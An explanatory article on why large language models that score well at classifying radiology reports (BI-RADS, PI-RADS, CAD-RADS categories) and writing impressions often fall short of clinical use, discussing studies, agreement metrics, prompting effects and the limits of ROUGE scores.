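# Why language models that score well on radiology reports often prove unusable in the clinic: report classification and summarisation

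## Radiology reports, the two tasks, and the argument from test score to clinical use

A radiology report is a text in which a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, describes what an X-ray, CT, MRI or ultrasound examination shows and what it probably means. Other doctors use the report to decide how to treat the patient. Researchers have tried to process these reports by computer since the 1990s, and since 2023 much of the effort has gone into large language models (LLMs), general text models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that take their instructions from a written prompt. Two common uses are sorting reports into categories, such as the BI-RADS categories that summarise a breast examination, and condensing the detailed part of a report into its short conclusion. LLMs often score well on tests of both tasks, but the researchers who test them often still advise against clinical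 use.

The gap between test scores and clinical use is older than LLMs. Casey, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic review of natural language processing applied to radiology reports*, reviewed 164 studies published between 2015 and October 2019. None fit the category that an earlier review had used for systems hospitals had built into their daily work. Only ten included external validation, meaning a test on data from an institution that did not supply the training data. Al Zaabi, Alshibli and colleagues (2025), in *Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology*, reviewed 67 studies from 2022 to 2024 and found a similar pattern. The newer models had strong results on structured text but little clinical validation, and 53 of the 67 studies were confined to a single centre.

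### How a report is made and who acts on it

A family doctor, surgeon or oncologist requests the examination and should supply the symptoms and, if possible, a specific question. A technologist acquires the images. The radiologist studies them, compares them with earlier ones and dictates the report. In teaching hospitals, a trainee often drafts a preliminary report, which a senior radiologist later corrects and signs. In its *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, the American College of Radiology, the main professional body of US radiologists, accepts preliminary reports for urgent decisions but asks departments to label and archive them, because doctors may act on them before the final version appears.

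The two parts of the report that matter most here are the Findings and the Impression. The Findings describe what the radiologist saw, such as a 12-millimetre mass and its shape, edge and position. The Impression is the short conclusion. The American College of Radiology wants one in every report unless the report is itself brief. It should give a specific diagnosis where possible, alternative diagnoses where appropriate, and any further tests the radiologist would suggest.

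An Impression is therefore more than a shortened copy of the Findings, because the radiologist leaves most of them out, ranks the rest and adds an opinion. That opinion depends partly on information outside the Findings. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) notes that a well-defined clinical question can help the radiologist offer a few likely and relevant diagnoses instead of a textbook list. A model that receives only the Findings does not have that question.

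Referring doctors rely heavily on the Impression. Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026), in *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, surveyed 1,253 French physicians about CT and MRI reports. They found that 81% always read the conclusion, while 38% always read the findings. The figure of 60% for those who read the whole report slightly overstates the practice, since more than half of that group read the findings depending on what the conclusion says. Another 17% read only the conclusion. Of all respondents, 56% copy the conclusion word for word into the patient's record, where a mistake can persist. The exact percentages may not hold for physicians in general, because only 7.4% of those invited replied and 71% of respondents were under 35.

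A much smaller survey had a similar result. In *Decoding collaboration obstacles* (2026), 23 of 59 clinicians who worked with neuroradiologists said they read mainly the impression. Nearly all of them also always or usually looked at the images. This gives them a chance to catch errors that someone reading only the text would miss, though not every referring doctor has the training to do so.

### The BI-RADS categories

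In breast imaging, the report's conclusion includes a category from 0 to 6, assigned under BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. Each category is paired with a recommended next step. Other RADS systems cover the prostate (PI-RADS), the coronary arteries (CAD-RADS) and other organs. The table below follows the American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025). *How Does ACR BI-RADS v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?* (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026) confirms that the table's probability ranges are the same as in the 2013 edition.

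| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer | Recommended next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | None given | More imaging, or comparison with earlier examinations |
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4 | Suspicious | Above 2%, below 95% | Tissue diagnosis, usually a needle biopsy |
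| 4A | Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | As for 4 |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | As for 4 |
| 4C | High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | As for 4 |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Tissue diagnosis |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Not applicable | Follow-up with surgeon or oncologist, and local treatment, usually surgery |

Categories 1 and 2 differ only in whether the radiologist has described something harmless, such as an oil cyst. The woman goes back to routine screening either way, so a system that confuses the two makes an error that counts against its score but doesn't change her care.

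Confusing category 2 with category 4, however, can harm the patient. If a system changes a 4 to a 2, a woman who needs a biopsy returns to routine screening, and if she has cancer, it keeps growing until someone notices. If it changes a 2 to a 4, a healthy woman may have an unnecessary biopsy. A management-changing error is a wrong category that would change what doctors do for the patient.

The distance between category numbers is a poor guide to which errors are of this kind. Categories 4 and 5 both lead to a biopsy, while category 3 leads to watching. Category 0 means the examination is unfinished, although its number makes it look like the mildest grade. Cancer risk does differ between categories 3 and 4, but most women in either category have no cancer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) cites follow-up data in which cancer turned up in 0.39% of category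 3 cases within two years, and a single-centre series in which about 8.8% of biopsied 4A lesions were malignant.

In the United States, the category also determines how soon the facility must report the result. *Quality standards*, the federal mammography rules in the eCFR, requires every mammography report to include an overall assessment in prescribed wording and any recommended action. If the assessment is "Suspicious" or "Highly Suggestive of Malignancy", the facility must inform both the patient and the referring clinician within seven days of the final interpretation. For other results, it has 30 days from the examination. Wrongly assigning category 2 could therefore delay notification as well as cancel the biopsy.

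### Two tasks, and a third that gets mixed up with them

Category assignment takes a report and returns a category. In category extraction, the report already states the category and the system only has to find it. In category inference, the system has to work it out from the Findings. Inference requires understanding the rules. In BI-RADS, for instance, the most suspicious finding determines the overall category, so a report with three harmless findings and one suspicious one is category 4.

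Akdal Dolek and Besler (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models in assigning PI-RADS v2.1 categories*, used a typical design. They gave structured prostate MRI reports from 146 patients to four models (GPT-4o, GPT-o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Experimental Advanced) and compared the models' categories with those that two radiologists had agreed on. GPT-o1's categories were the closest match. The radiologists' consensus was the reference standard, the answer against which researchers mark a system's output. In such studies, the reference standard is usually an expert's judgement rather than a biopsy result.

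Impression writing turns the Findings into a short conclusion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, tested LLMs on this task with brain MRI reports from several centres. They added a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians judge or use a system's outputs on selected cases outside routine care. Encouraging results predate LLMs. According to *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (2026), radiologists rated the output of a 2018 sequence-to-sequence neural network as equivalent to human-written impressions in 67% of cases. Impressions are harder to mark than categories because two good radiologists can write different but correct Impressions from the same Findings.

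Both tasks begin with text written by a radiologist who has already looked at the images and decided what is abnormal. Writing a report from the images is harder because the model must also do that part. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* (2026) divides reporting into two steps, identifying the abnormalities and then combining them with the clinical context to form an impression. For the first step, it cites a test in which GPT-4V, the 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images, showed limited accuracy at identifying abnormalities on chest radiographs. For the second, it cites several studies in which LLMs wrote the impression from written findings alone.

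It is easy to quote a result for one of these tasks as if it applied to another, partly because reviews group them together. Al Zaabi and colleagues have a theme called "report generation and summarization" with 16 studies, of which fourteen concern generating reports and just one concerns summarising them. Two more summarisation studies appear under other themes. A figure for the whole theme would therefore be almost no guide to how well models summarise. Accuracy also varies widely within the review, exceeding 94% for simplifying reports but ranging from 16% to 86% for diagnosis. GPT-4V's difficulty with chest radiographs is no evidence that a text model will summarise Findings badly, and a model that summarises them well may still be useless at interpreting scans.

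### Three kinds of system

The oldest approach uses hand-written rules that search the text for particular words and patterns. *A scoping review of natural language processing of radiology reports* (Saha, Burns and Kulkarni, 2023) covers 44 studies of breast reports, 18 of which used rules alone. Rules are easy to inspect and need little data, but nobody can foresee every misspelling and turn of phrase. Six of the studies used BERT-type classifiers. These start from BERT, a language model that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Researchers train it further on reports that people have labelled, and it then picks one of those labels for each new report. Such a classifier cannot write an Impression, whereas an LLM can both classify reports and write Impressions. A user can prompt an LLM, or a developer can fine-tune it by continuing its training on examples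 of the task. For classification, Al Zaabi and colleagues judged BERT-type and other specialised models more dependable than general LLMs, after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had given weak or inconsistent results on liver categories and cancer staging. But their search ended in December 2024, and developers have long since replaced both models, so that ranking may well be out of date.

### What the common measures measure

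Suppose that, by the reference standard, 50 of 1,000 breast reports belong in a category that calls for a biopsy. A system flags 60 reports for biopsy, 40 of them correctly, so it misses 10 reports and raises 20 false alarms.

- Accuracy is the share of all reports on which the system gives the reference answer: 970 of 1,000, or 97%.
- Sensitivity is the share of the reports needing a biopsy that the system catches: 40 of 50, or 80%.
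- Specificity is the share of the other reports that it correctly leaves alone: 930 of 950, or about 98%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are right: 40 of 60, or about 67%.

A useless system that never flagged anything would still be 95% accurate on this sample. Its sensitivity would be zero.

Agreement coefficients try to correct for the matches that two raters would reach by luck. One that appears often in this field is Gwet's AC1:

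AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The result depends on the estimate of chance agreement. With two possible answers, Gwet's estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of reports that the two raters put in the biopsy group. In the example, the reference puts 5% there and the system 6%, so π is 0.055 and chance agreement is about 0.104. AC1 is then (0.970 − 0.104) / (1 − 0.104), or about 0.97.

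The better-known Cohen's kappa uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. It multiplies the two raters' shares for each answer and adds up the results, which here gives 0.896. Kappa for the same system on the same reports is only 0.71. Gwet designed AC1 partly because kappa can drop sharply when nearly all cases fall into one category, even if the raters rarely disagree. That aim is reasonable, but on a sample with few suspicious reports, a system can miss every one of them and still get a high AC1. The system that never flags anything gets an AC1 of about 0.95 and a kappa of 0. AC1 in its basic form also penalises mistaking a 1 for a 2 as much as mistaking a 4 for a 2. Weighted coefficients, such as the weighted kappa that Akdal Dolek and Besler used, penalise some disagreements more than others, typically according to how far apart the categories are.

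All these figures measure agreement with the reference standard, which in category assignment is a category rather than a disease. Kaplan and Aydemir cite a large series in which about 34% of category 4 assessments turned out to be cancer. If a system worked as designed and reproduced those radiologists' categories perfectly, most of its category 4 patients would still be sent for a biopsy that found no cancer.

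### From score to use

A system is clinically usable if it is safe enough, useful to the person who has to check its output, and supported by enough evidence for a hospital or regulator to authorise it. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a drafting tool that rarely makes mistakes is of no use to a radiologist who takes longer to check the draft than to dictate the report.

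A test score of 95% does not by itself show that a hospital can use the model. That conclusion requires six further premises.

1. The test poses the clinic's task. If the clinic wants a category for freshly dictated Findings, a test on reports that already state the category measures a different skill.
2. The score measures what readers need to be right. For an Impression, somebody first has to decide what a right one is.
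3. The test reports resemble the clinic's, in language, in reporting habits and in the mix of easy and hard cases. Of the breast-report studies that Saha and colleagues reviewed, 35 of 44 drew on a single institution.
4. The average score reflects harm. This fails if a system earns its points on the many normal reports and loses them on the few that call for a biopsy.
5. Clinicians do better with the output than without it. A radiologist still has to sign the report, so any gain has to survive the time and attention that checking takes.
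6. The evidence is enough for a hospital or regulator to rely on. A single retrospective test of a model that the vendor has since replaced may not be.

The argument works only if all six hold. Someone who was 90% sure of each, and treated them as independent, should be only about 53% sure of all of them together. They are not fully independent, since a careful research team will tend to get several right at once, but the arithmetic helps explain how a study can have an excellent score and a cautious last paragraph without contradiction.

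If a premise is false, the test score no longer supports the conclusion, but other evidence still may. A hospital that used a system in routine care and recorded the errors, the time spent and the consequences for patients would hardly need the first four premises, because it would have measured directly what a test score can only indicate indirectly.

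## Finding a category that is written down and working out one that is not

Researchers use names like "BI-RADS classification" for studies of three different tasks, which are extracting a category written in the report, inferring one that is not, and predicting whether a biopsy will find cancer. These tasks differ so much in difficulty that a score on one, however high, is poor evidence about performance on another. The task tested is often not the one the clinic needs done.

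### One report, three tasks

Consider a short invented report:

> Left breast: new 14 mm irregular mass with indistinct margins. Right breast: coarse popcorn-like calcification, unchanged. Conclusion: suspicious mass in the left breast. BI-RADS 4B. Biopsy recommended.

A system doing extraction receives the whole report and returns 4B. It needs no knowledge of breast cancer. A search for "BI-RADS" followed by a number would work on this report, though it might fail on one that also mentioned last year's BI-RADS 3 or gave each breast its own category. Marking is easy because the right answer is written in the report.

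To test inference, the tester deletes everything from "Conclusion" onwards. To reach category 4, the system must now classify popcorn-like calcification as harmless and an irregular mass with indistinct margins as suspicious, then base the overall category on the worse finding. Choosing between 4A, 4B and 4C is harder, because BI-RADS separates them by likelihood of cancer and the text gives no likelihood. The radiologist who chose 4B had seen the images. A colleague might have chosen 4C, so a system that answers 4C could be marked wrong for a defensible answer.

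For outcome prediction, the right answer comes from a pathologist and isn't in the report. Even a system that understood the report perfectly could only estimate the probability of cancer, which for a 4B lesion is at most 50%. If radiologists grade accurately, a system that called every 4B lesion benign would be right at least half the time while missing every cancer.

A registry or an audit that works through old reports needs extraction. A radiologist who wants a suggested category before signing, or a hospital whose reports don't state categories, needs inference. US rules already require an assessment in every mammography report, so inference is useful for those reports mainly while they are still drafts, or to check that the stated category fits the description.

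### Extraction: BI-RADS BERT and later systems

Despite the model's name, the headline figure of 98% for BI-RADS BERT does not measure how well it assigns BI-RADS categories. Kuling, Curpen and Martel (2022), in *BI-RADS BERT and Using Section Segmentation to Understand Radiology Reports*, built the model from reports written at one Toronto hospital between 2005 and 2020. They began with pre-training, in which a model learns the language of a field from unlabelled text. They hid words in 155,000 breast reports, which contained about 25 million words in total, and trained the model to guess the missing ones. They also gave it its own vocabulary, in which "mammogram" is a single unit, whereas the original BERT splits the word into four pieces.

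A clinical coordinator, advised by an experienced breast radiologist, then labelled each sentence in 900 reports by section, such as history, findings or impression. The coordinator also labelled each report for six facts: the type of examination, its purpose, any previous cancer, menopausal status, breast density, and how strongly normal breast tissue lights up on MRI. Kuling and colleagues trained the model to sort sentences into sections, which it did with 97.8% accuracy. Finally, they trained a separate classifier for each fact and gave it only the section where that fact normally appears. These classifiers were 95.9% accurate overall, compared with 78.9% for the original BERT given whole reports.

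Pre-training on the 155,000 breast reports contributed little to BI-RADS BERT's 98% score. Alongside each sentence, the model received the previous sentence's label, the sentence's position and the length of the report. The original BERT scored 97.7% with the same information. Without it, BI-RADS BERT scored 94.1%, slightly below the original's 95.4%. Pre-training on breast reports helped more when labels were scarce, and in extracting most of the six facts. For breast density, however, BI-RADS BERT scored 92.7%, below the 95.8% of a BERT model trained on general clinical notes.

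Sorting the sentences first was more useful, and accuracy alone understates the benefit. When BI-RADS BERT read whole reports to find the purpose of the examination, it was 93.9% accurate but scored only 7.1% on a measure that gives extra weight to rare answers. When it read just the history section, accuracy rose to 97.2% and the other measure to 96.2%.

None of the six facts is the BI-RADS category. The model can find the sentence that contains the category, but Kuling and colleagues did not train a classifier to read the category or to work it out when it is not written down. They had no separate test set. Instead, they divided the 900 reports into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. This is a respectable method for a small dataset, but they used the same reports to choose settings, which can make the results look better than they are. They asked for tests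 on other hospitals' reports. The results are encouraging for their stated purpose of gathering data for large epidemiological studies, but they are not evidence that a model can grade a breast examination.

A more recent system does extract the category. In *Extracting structured data from unstructured breast imaging reports with transformer-based models*, Carrilero-Mardones, Pérez-Martín and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 286 Spanish reports from two Madrid hospitals into English and trained several models to fill in a table of 19 categorical items. The best was BioGPT, a small generative model that predates current chatbots and was trained on biomedical abstracts. It gave the right BI-RADS category for 63 of 64 test reports (98%). A much simpler model that uses only word frequencies was right for 80%.

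Some of the other scores in that table look better than they are. Many reports don't mention the shape or margin of a lump, and the right answer is then "unknown". Carrilero-Mardones and colleagues point out that a system can score well by often answering "unknown", so they also report the macro F1 score. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for one answer, and the macro version averages it over all answers, so that a rare answer counts as much as a common one. On the margin of the lump, the word-frequency model was 92% accurate but had a macro F1 of only 65%. BioGPT scored 96% and 91%, although the test used only 25 reports.

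Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping BI-RADS classification using large language models and transformers*, moved towards inferring the category by using only the descriptive part of Chinese breast MRI reports. A fine-tuned version of Qwen, Alibaba's LLM, rewrote each description under ten headings and entered "not mentioned" for anything the radiologist had left out. A smaller classifier then took both the original and the rewritten description as input. The "not mentioned" entries helped, perhaps because radiologists tend to leave out what they don't see.

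Despite the title, the classifier sorts reports into only two groups, follow-up (categories 1 to 3) and biopsy (categories 4A to 6). It therefore cannot separate a woman who should return to routine screening from one who needs another scan in six months. It also puts category 6 in the biopsy group, although those patients already have biopsy-proven cancer. Within these limits it did well, with an area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random biopsy report above a random follow-up report, of 0.95 on 2,376 reports from the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.93 on 5,043 reports from another hospital. Few studies in this field have an external test that large. However, about three quarters of the reports belonged in the biopsy group, a far higher share than in a screening service.

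The word "category" can mislead. Carrilero-Mardones and colleagues describe Liu and colleagues' system as extracting "BI-RADS categories", which is true if "categories" means the ten descriptive headings but not if it means the numbers 0 to 6.

### Inference: the prostate studies

Two studies of prostate MRI reports isolate the task of working out a category that is not written down. In *Assessing the performance of ChatGPT and Bard/Gemini against radiologists*, Lee, Kessler and colleagues (2024) took the reports of 100 consecutive men and deleted the clinical history, the concluding remarks and the PI-RADS category. They gave each edited report to chatbots with the prompt "PI-RADS?" after a case number. Two radiologists also assigned categories from the edited reports.

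| Reader | When tested | Matches with the original category, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologist | Not given | 95 |
| Junior radiologist | Not given | 90 |
| GPT-3.5 | September–October 2023 | 67 |
| Bard | September–October 2023 | 67 |
| GPT-4o mini | August–September 2024 | 83 |
| Gemini 1.5 | August–September 2024 | 79 |

The radiologists' scores show that the edited text still held enough information to recover the category nearly every time. The same seems to be true of breast reports. Dai and colleagues cite work by Cozzi and colleagues in which radiologists who read only the findings agreed almost perfectly on the BI-RADS category, with an AC1 of 0.91. So missing information in the text can't explain why a model does badly at inference.

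Bard gave a PI-RADS category of 6, which does not exist, to two men whose original categories were 4 and 5. This mistake is among the least dangerous because one line of code can reject any number above 5, but this would not exclude a wrong category that does exist. Many of the newer models' mistakes were mild. GPT-4o mini gave category 5 to 11 men, compared with 20 in the original reports, and it put every man from categories 4 and 5 in one of those two categories. At least nine of its 17 errors were therefore 5s that it had labelled as 4s, and both categories mean a high probability of cancer.

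The models sometimes gave different answers for the same report, which accuracy measured on a single run doesn't reveal. Lee and colleagues compared each model's first answer with its answers in three further runs on the same report. GPT-4o mini gave the same category every time for 76% of reports and Gemini for 75%. The two radiologists, rereading the reports more than nine months later, chose the same category as before in 92% and 94% of cases.

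Akdal Dolek and Besler compared four newer models in December 2024 and found that the difficulty lay in category 3, which means that the scan is equivocal. GPT-o1 was right on 93% of low-risk reports (categories 1 and 2) and all the high-risk ones (4 and 5), but on only 21 of 28 reports in category 3. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 15 of those 28. No model invented a category. The models tended to settle equivocal cases with evidence from outside the scan, and often moved a patient up a category when the report mentioned a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. PSA is reasonable evidence of cancer, but PI-RADS doesn't count it, so the models were estimating overall suspicion of cancer rather than the PI-RADS category.

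People find the middle category hard too. In Lee and colleagues' test, the junior radiologist's F1 score on category 3 was 0.47, lower than GPT-4o mini's 0.60, though only nine reports were in that category. Some of the models' shortfall there probably reflects an unclear boundary in PI-RADS itself. Better engineering won't make a system agree with a reference standard more reliably than the people who set that standard agree with each other.

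### How far the prompt moves the score

Lee and colleagues used a very short prompt, so they may have understated what the models could do. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Reporting and Data Systems Categorization*, compared three prompts. Experienced radiologists composed 30 reports based on real cases, ten each for the liver, lung and ovarian RADS systems, and made most of them difficult. In September 2023 the team ran each report six times through GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2. The first prompt only named the guideline. The second added a template for the answer and its reasoning, and the third also supplied the guideline as a PDF.

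With the plain prompt, Claude 2 gave the right category for an average of 12 of the 30 reports. The template made no difference, but the guideline raised its score to 21. GPT-4 scored 11 with the plain prompt, 13 with the template and 12 with the guideline. The guideline may have helped GPT-4 less because it could reach the PDF only through a plug-in. When Wu and colleagues also required the explanation to be free of errors, Claude 2's best score fell to 17.

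A prompt can fix only some of the models' mistakes. The models invented lung categories 5 and 6 and used a liver category that the guideline had dropped years before. Supplying the guideline stopped Claude 2 from inventing categories. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, did much better on the 2018 liver rules than on the 2022 lung rules (104 correct answers out of 180 against 40). Giving a model the current rules is an obvious remedy for that, and any hospital using the 2025 edition of BI-RADS should do so. But Claude 2 also placed a 12 mm lung nodule in the 6 to 8 mm range, even though it had both the measurement and the rule.

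Some of the highest scores in this field, and the largest effects of prompting, come from studies of CAD-RADS, which grades narrowing of the coronary arteries from 0 to 5. *ChatGPT vs Gemini* (Silbergleit, Tóth and colleagues, 2024) gave models the findings from 100 recent coronary CT reports. GPT-4o matched the radiologists' category in 87% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 51%. The whole prompt was "What is the CAD-RADS score for the following cardiac CTA report?"

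The way the reports were written explains the 87% score from one plain question better than the idea that prompts hardly matter. Radiologists had used a template that described each artery as having no, minimal, mild, moderate or severe narrowing, or as blocked. Those six descriptions correspond to CAD-RADS categories 0 to 5. The model had to find the worst description and match it to its number, so the task lay somewhere between extraction and inference. It still made mistakes on some reports with long sentences or mentions of stents and bypass grafts, and it once answered "CAD-RADS 6", a category that does not exist.

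Later researchers have overlooked this detail. In *Large language model-assisted CAD-RADS classification*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) found GPT-4o only 54% accurate on 2,100 reports and thought their brief prompt was the main reason. They wrote that two earlier studies of GPT-4o, which reported the 87% and a 93% for complete CAD-RADS codes, had given the model more guidance. That cannot be right for the 87%, because Rong and colleagues' prompt was longer than Silbergleit and colleagues', since it listed the permitted categories. The template is a more likely reason for the difference, along with the sample, which Rong and colleagues had deliberately filled with equal numbers of every category, including the rare and awkward ones.

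The largest effect of a prompt that Rong and colleagues cite comes from Kaya (2025), *Enhancing the CAD-RADS™ 2.0 category assignment performance of ChatGPT and DeepSeek*, in which ChatGPT o1 rose from 14% to 98% and DeepSeek-R1 from 8% to 93%. Kaya used 20 reports from MIMIC-IV, a research database of US hospital records, to write a detailed few-shot prompt (one with worked examples), then compared it with a plain prompt on 100 modified reports from the same database.

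o1's score probably rose sevenfold with examples because the plain prompt had left the form of the answer unclear, rather than because the examples improved its understanding of coronary disease. Random guessing among seven equally common categories would give 14%. The current version of CAD-RADS adds codes for the amount of plaque and for features such as stents, and models tend to omit them unless told to include them. In Silbergleit and colleagues' test, GPT-4o added the stent code for two of the six patients who needed it and never added the one for bypass grafts. If Kaya marked the complete code, a model could grade the narrowing correctly every time and still be marked wrong on most reports.

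A very low score from a plain prompt may therefore be a poor measure of what a model can do. A score of 98% measures how well it does on reports that resemble those used to write the prompt. Kaya's examples and test reports came from one database, so the result may not carry over to another hospital's style. The prompt is part of the system, so a hospital that changes a few lines of it is no longer using the system that was tested.

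### What newer models change

The gap in category inference appears to be closing. In Lee and colleagues' study, OpenAI's chatbots improved from 67% to 83% in about a year with the same prompt. Radiologists don't always agree on the category either. In *Comparative evaluation of large language models* (Lorusso, Ruscino and colleagues, 2026), a junior and a senior radiologist gave the same category to 177 of 196 coronary reports, or 90%. Rong and colleagues put the accuracy of GPT-4o and DeepSeek in that study at 91% and 92%, so the two general chatbots agreed with the senior radiologist about as often as the junior one did.

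Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, also seem to answer questions about the rules better. *Reasoning vs. conventional large language models for BI-RADS educational questions answering* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in February 2025 on the 49 frequently asked questions from the BI-RADS manual. Three breast radiologists scored the answers from 1 to 5. The two reasoning models, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had a median score of 3.7, compared with 2.7 for the other six.

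The advantage shrank on the eight questions that required considering several facts about the patient at once, where the reasoning models' median fell from 4.0 to 2.7. When asked about swollen lymph nodes in the armpit, for example, they often assigned a category without considering whether the swelling was on one side or both, or whether the patient had an infection. Eight questions are too few to conclude much from, and answering questions about a manual isn't the same as grading a report. But the weakness resembles the one in the prostate studies, where the models struggled to decide which facts should count.

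Explicit numerical rules make part of the problem avoidable. For CAD-RADS, Rong and colleagues suggest that the LLM should only extract the narrowing in each artery, and that ordinary software should then apply the rules. This would replace most of the inference with extraction, the task language models have done best, and the software would not make errors such as placing 12 mm between 6 and 8. The approach would help less with BI-RADS, because the choice between 4A and 4B depends on a radiologist's estimate of risk, for which there is no formula to program.

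None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The newest was ChatGPT-5, which Rong and colleagues tested in the autumn of 2025. Bard's imaginary category 6 is not evidence about the models a hospital could use now, and the latest ones probably do better on explicit rules. Whether they do better on equivocal reports is an open question, and answering it would require a test with many such reports.

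### Predicting the biopsy result

Better reasoning should help least with predicting outcomes, because the text lacks the necessary information. Dai, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and DeepSeek-R1*, collected the mammography reports of 307 women whose lesions a radiologist had placed in category 4 and who had a biopsy or surgery within a month. Half of the lesions were malignant. Between July 2024 and March 2025, the team removed the category from each report and asked the three models to assign one. They counted 4A or lower as predicting a benign lesion and 4B or higher as predicting cancer.

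| Reader | Cancers called malignant | Benign lesions called benign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 40% | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93% | 29% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 43% | 0.64 |
| Junior radiologist | 68% | 76% | 0.72 |
| Senior radiologist | 81% | 68% | 0.75 |

The radiologists in the comparison had the images, while the models had only the report text, so the models' low AUCs are weak evidence that they read reports badly. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model, did not do meaningfully better than the others.

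The scoring rule can also make a model that is excellent at inferring categories look poor at predicting outcomes. The rule counts 4B as a prediction of cancer, but Dai and colleagues cite US data in which 22% of lesions in that category turned out to be cancer. A model that correctly assigned 4B to such lesions would be marked wrong for nearly four in five of them. These models were not excellent at inferring categories either, with overall F1 scores between 36% and 48% when Dai and colleagues marked them against the senior radiologist's choice of 4A, 4B or 4C.

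The models relied too much on size and alarming words. DeepSeek-R1 gave category 4C to a well-defined 88 mm lump, which the radiologist had graded 4A and which proved to be a fibroadenoma, a common benign growth. Both DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus mentioned reassuring features, such as a harmless type of calcification, but gave more weight to suspicious ones.

A woman in category 4 is already due for a biopsy, which would catch a cancer without any help from a model. It is therefore doubtful that the models' high sensitivity would help radiologists miss fewer cancers in these patients, although Dai and colleagues suggest it could. Claude 3 Opus caught 93% of the cancers, but only by calling roughly four in five of all the lesions malignant. A prediction would be useful here only if it let some women safely avoid a biopsy. Had doctors followed the models, between 29% and 43% of the women with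 benign lesions would have avoided one, but between 7% and 16% of the cancers would not have been biopsied.

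## What summary scores measure, and who decides that a summary is right

Good radiologists can write different Impressions from the same Findings, so a researcher who scores generated Impressions has to choose a reference, which can be a text or a person, and a rule for comparing the output with it. The second premise, that the score measures what readers need the Impression to get right, depends on both choices.

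The two kinds of mistake that matter most to readers are leaving out a clinically relevant finding (an omission) and including a statement that the source does not support (often called a hallucination).

### Counting shared words

The obvious reference is the Impression that the original radiologist wrote, and a common rule is ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words two texts have in common. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, ignores word order:

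ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the reference)

A reference summary might read "No evidence of pneumothorax or pleural effusion", meaning there is no air or fluid between the lung and the chest wall. If a model copies the sentence but drops "No", all six of its words appear among the reference's seven, so its word-overlap score is 12/13, or 0.92, even though it reports two serious abnormalities that the patient doesn't have. If another model writes the correct paraphrase "Lungs fully expanded; pleural spaces clear", only one of its six words, "pleural", appears in the reference, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15.

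Other versions of ROUGE have the same problem. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words and gives the false sentence 0.91 and the paraphrase 0. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps, and here gives the same scores as ROUGE-1. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, also counts shared words and phrases. *RadSEM* (2026) notes that overlap can stay high when a report swaps left for right, or normal for abnormal.

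On average, word overlap carries some information about errors in real outputs. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) compared BLEU and ROUGE-L with radiologists' judgements of reports on cone-beam CT, a scan used mainly in dentistry. The scores' correlations with the number of omissions were between −0.45 and −0.48, so reports that shared more words with the reference tended to leave out less. Correlations with incorrect statements were weaker, between −0.32 and −0.36. This makes sense, since leaving out a finding usually removes several words, but changing a single word can make a statement false.

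Overlap scores also depend on house style. In *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions* (Sorin, Collins and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B wrote impressions for 599 CT scans of the lung arteries. Showing the models similar past reports brought their wording closer to the original impressions. The term "textual alignment" is accurate because a model can learn a department's phrasing without making fewer clinical mistakes.

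In a test on 100 Chinese ultrasound reports, published in 2025, a model's ROUGE-L score tripled while doctors' marks for correctness barely changed. Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen wrote impressions from the reports in January 2024, first with a plain prompt and then with three example reports in the prompt. The examples raised its ROUGE-L score from 0.14 to 0.44. Two thoracic surgeons and a radiologist, who did not know which prompt had produced each impression, gave both sets almost the same marks for completeness (4.49 and 4.51 out of 5) and correctness (4.00 and 4.04), but their marks for conciseness rose from 1.38 to 3.65. The examples had mainly made the impressions briefer, but someone who saw only the ROUGE scores might have concluded that the impressions had become far more accurate.

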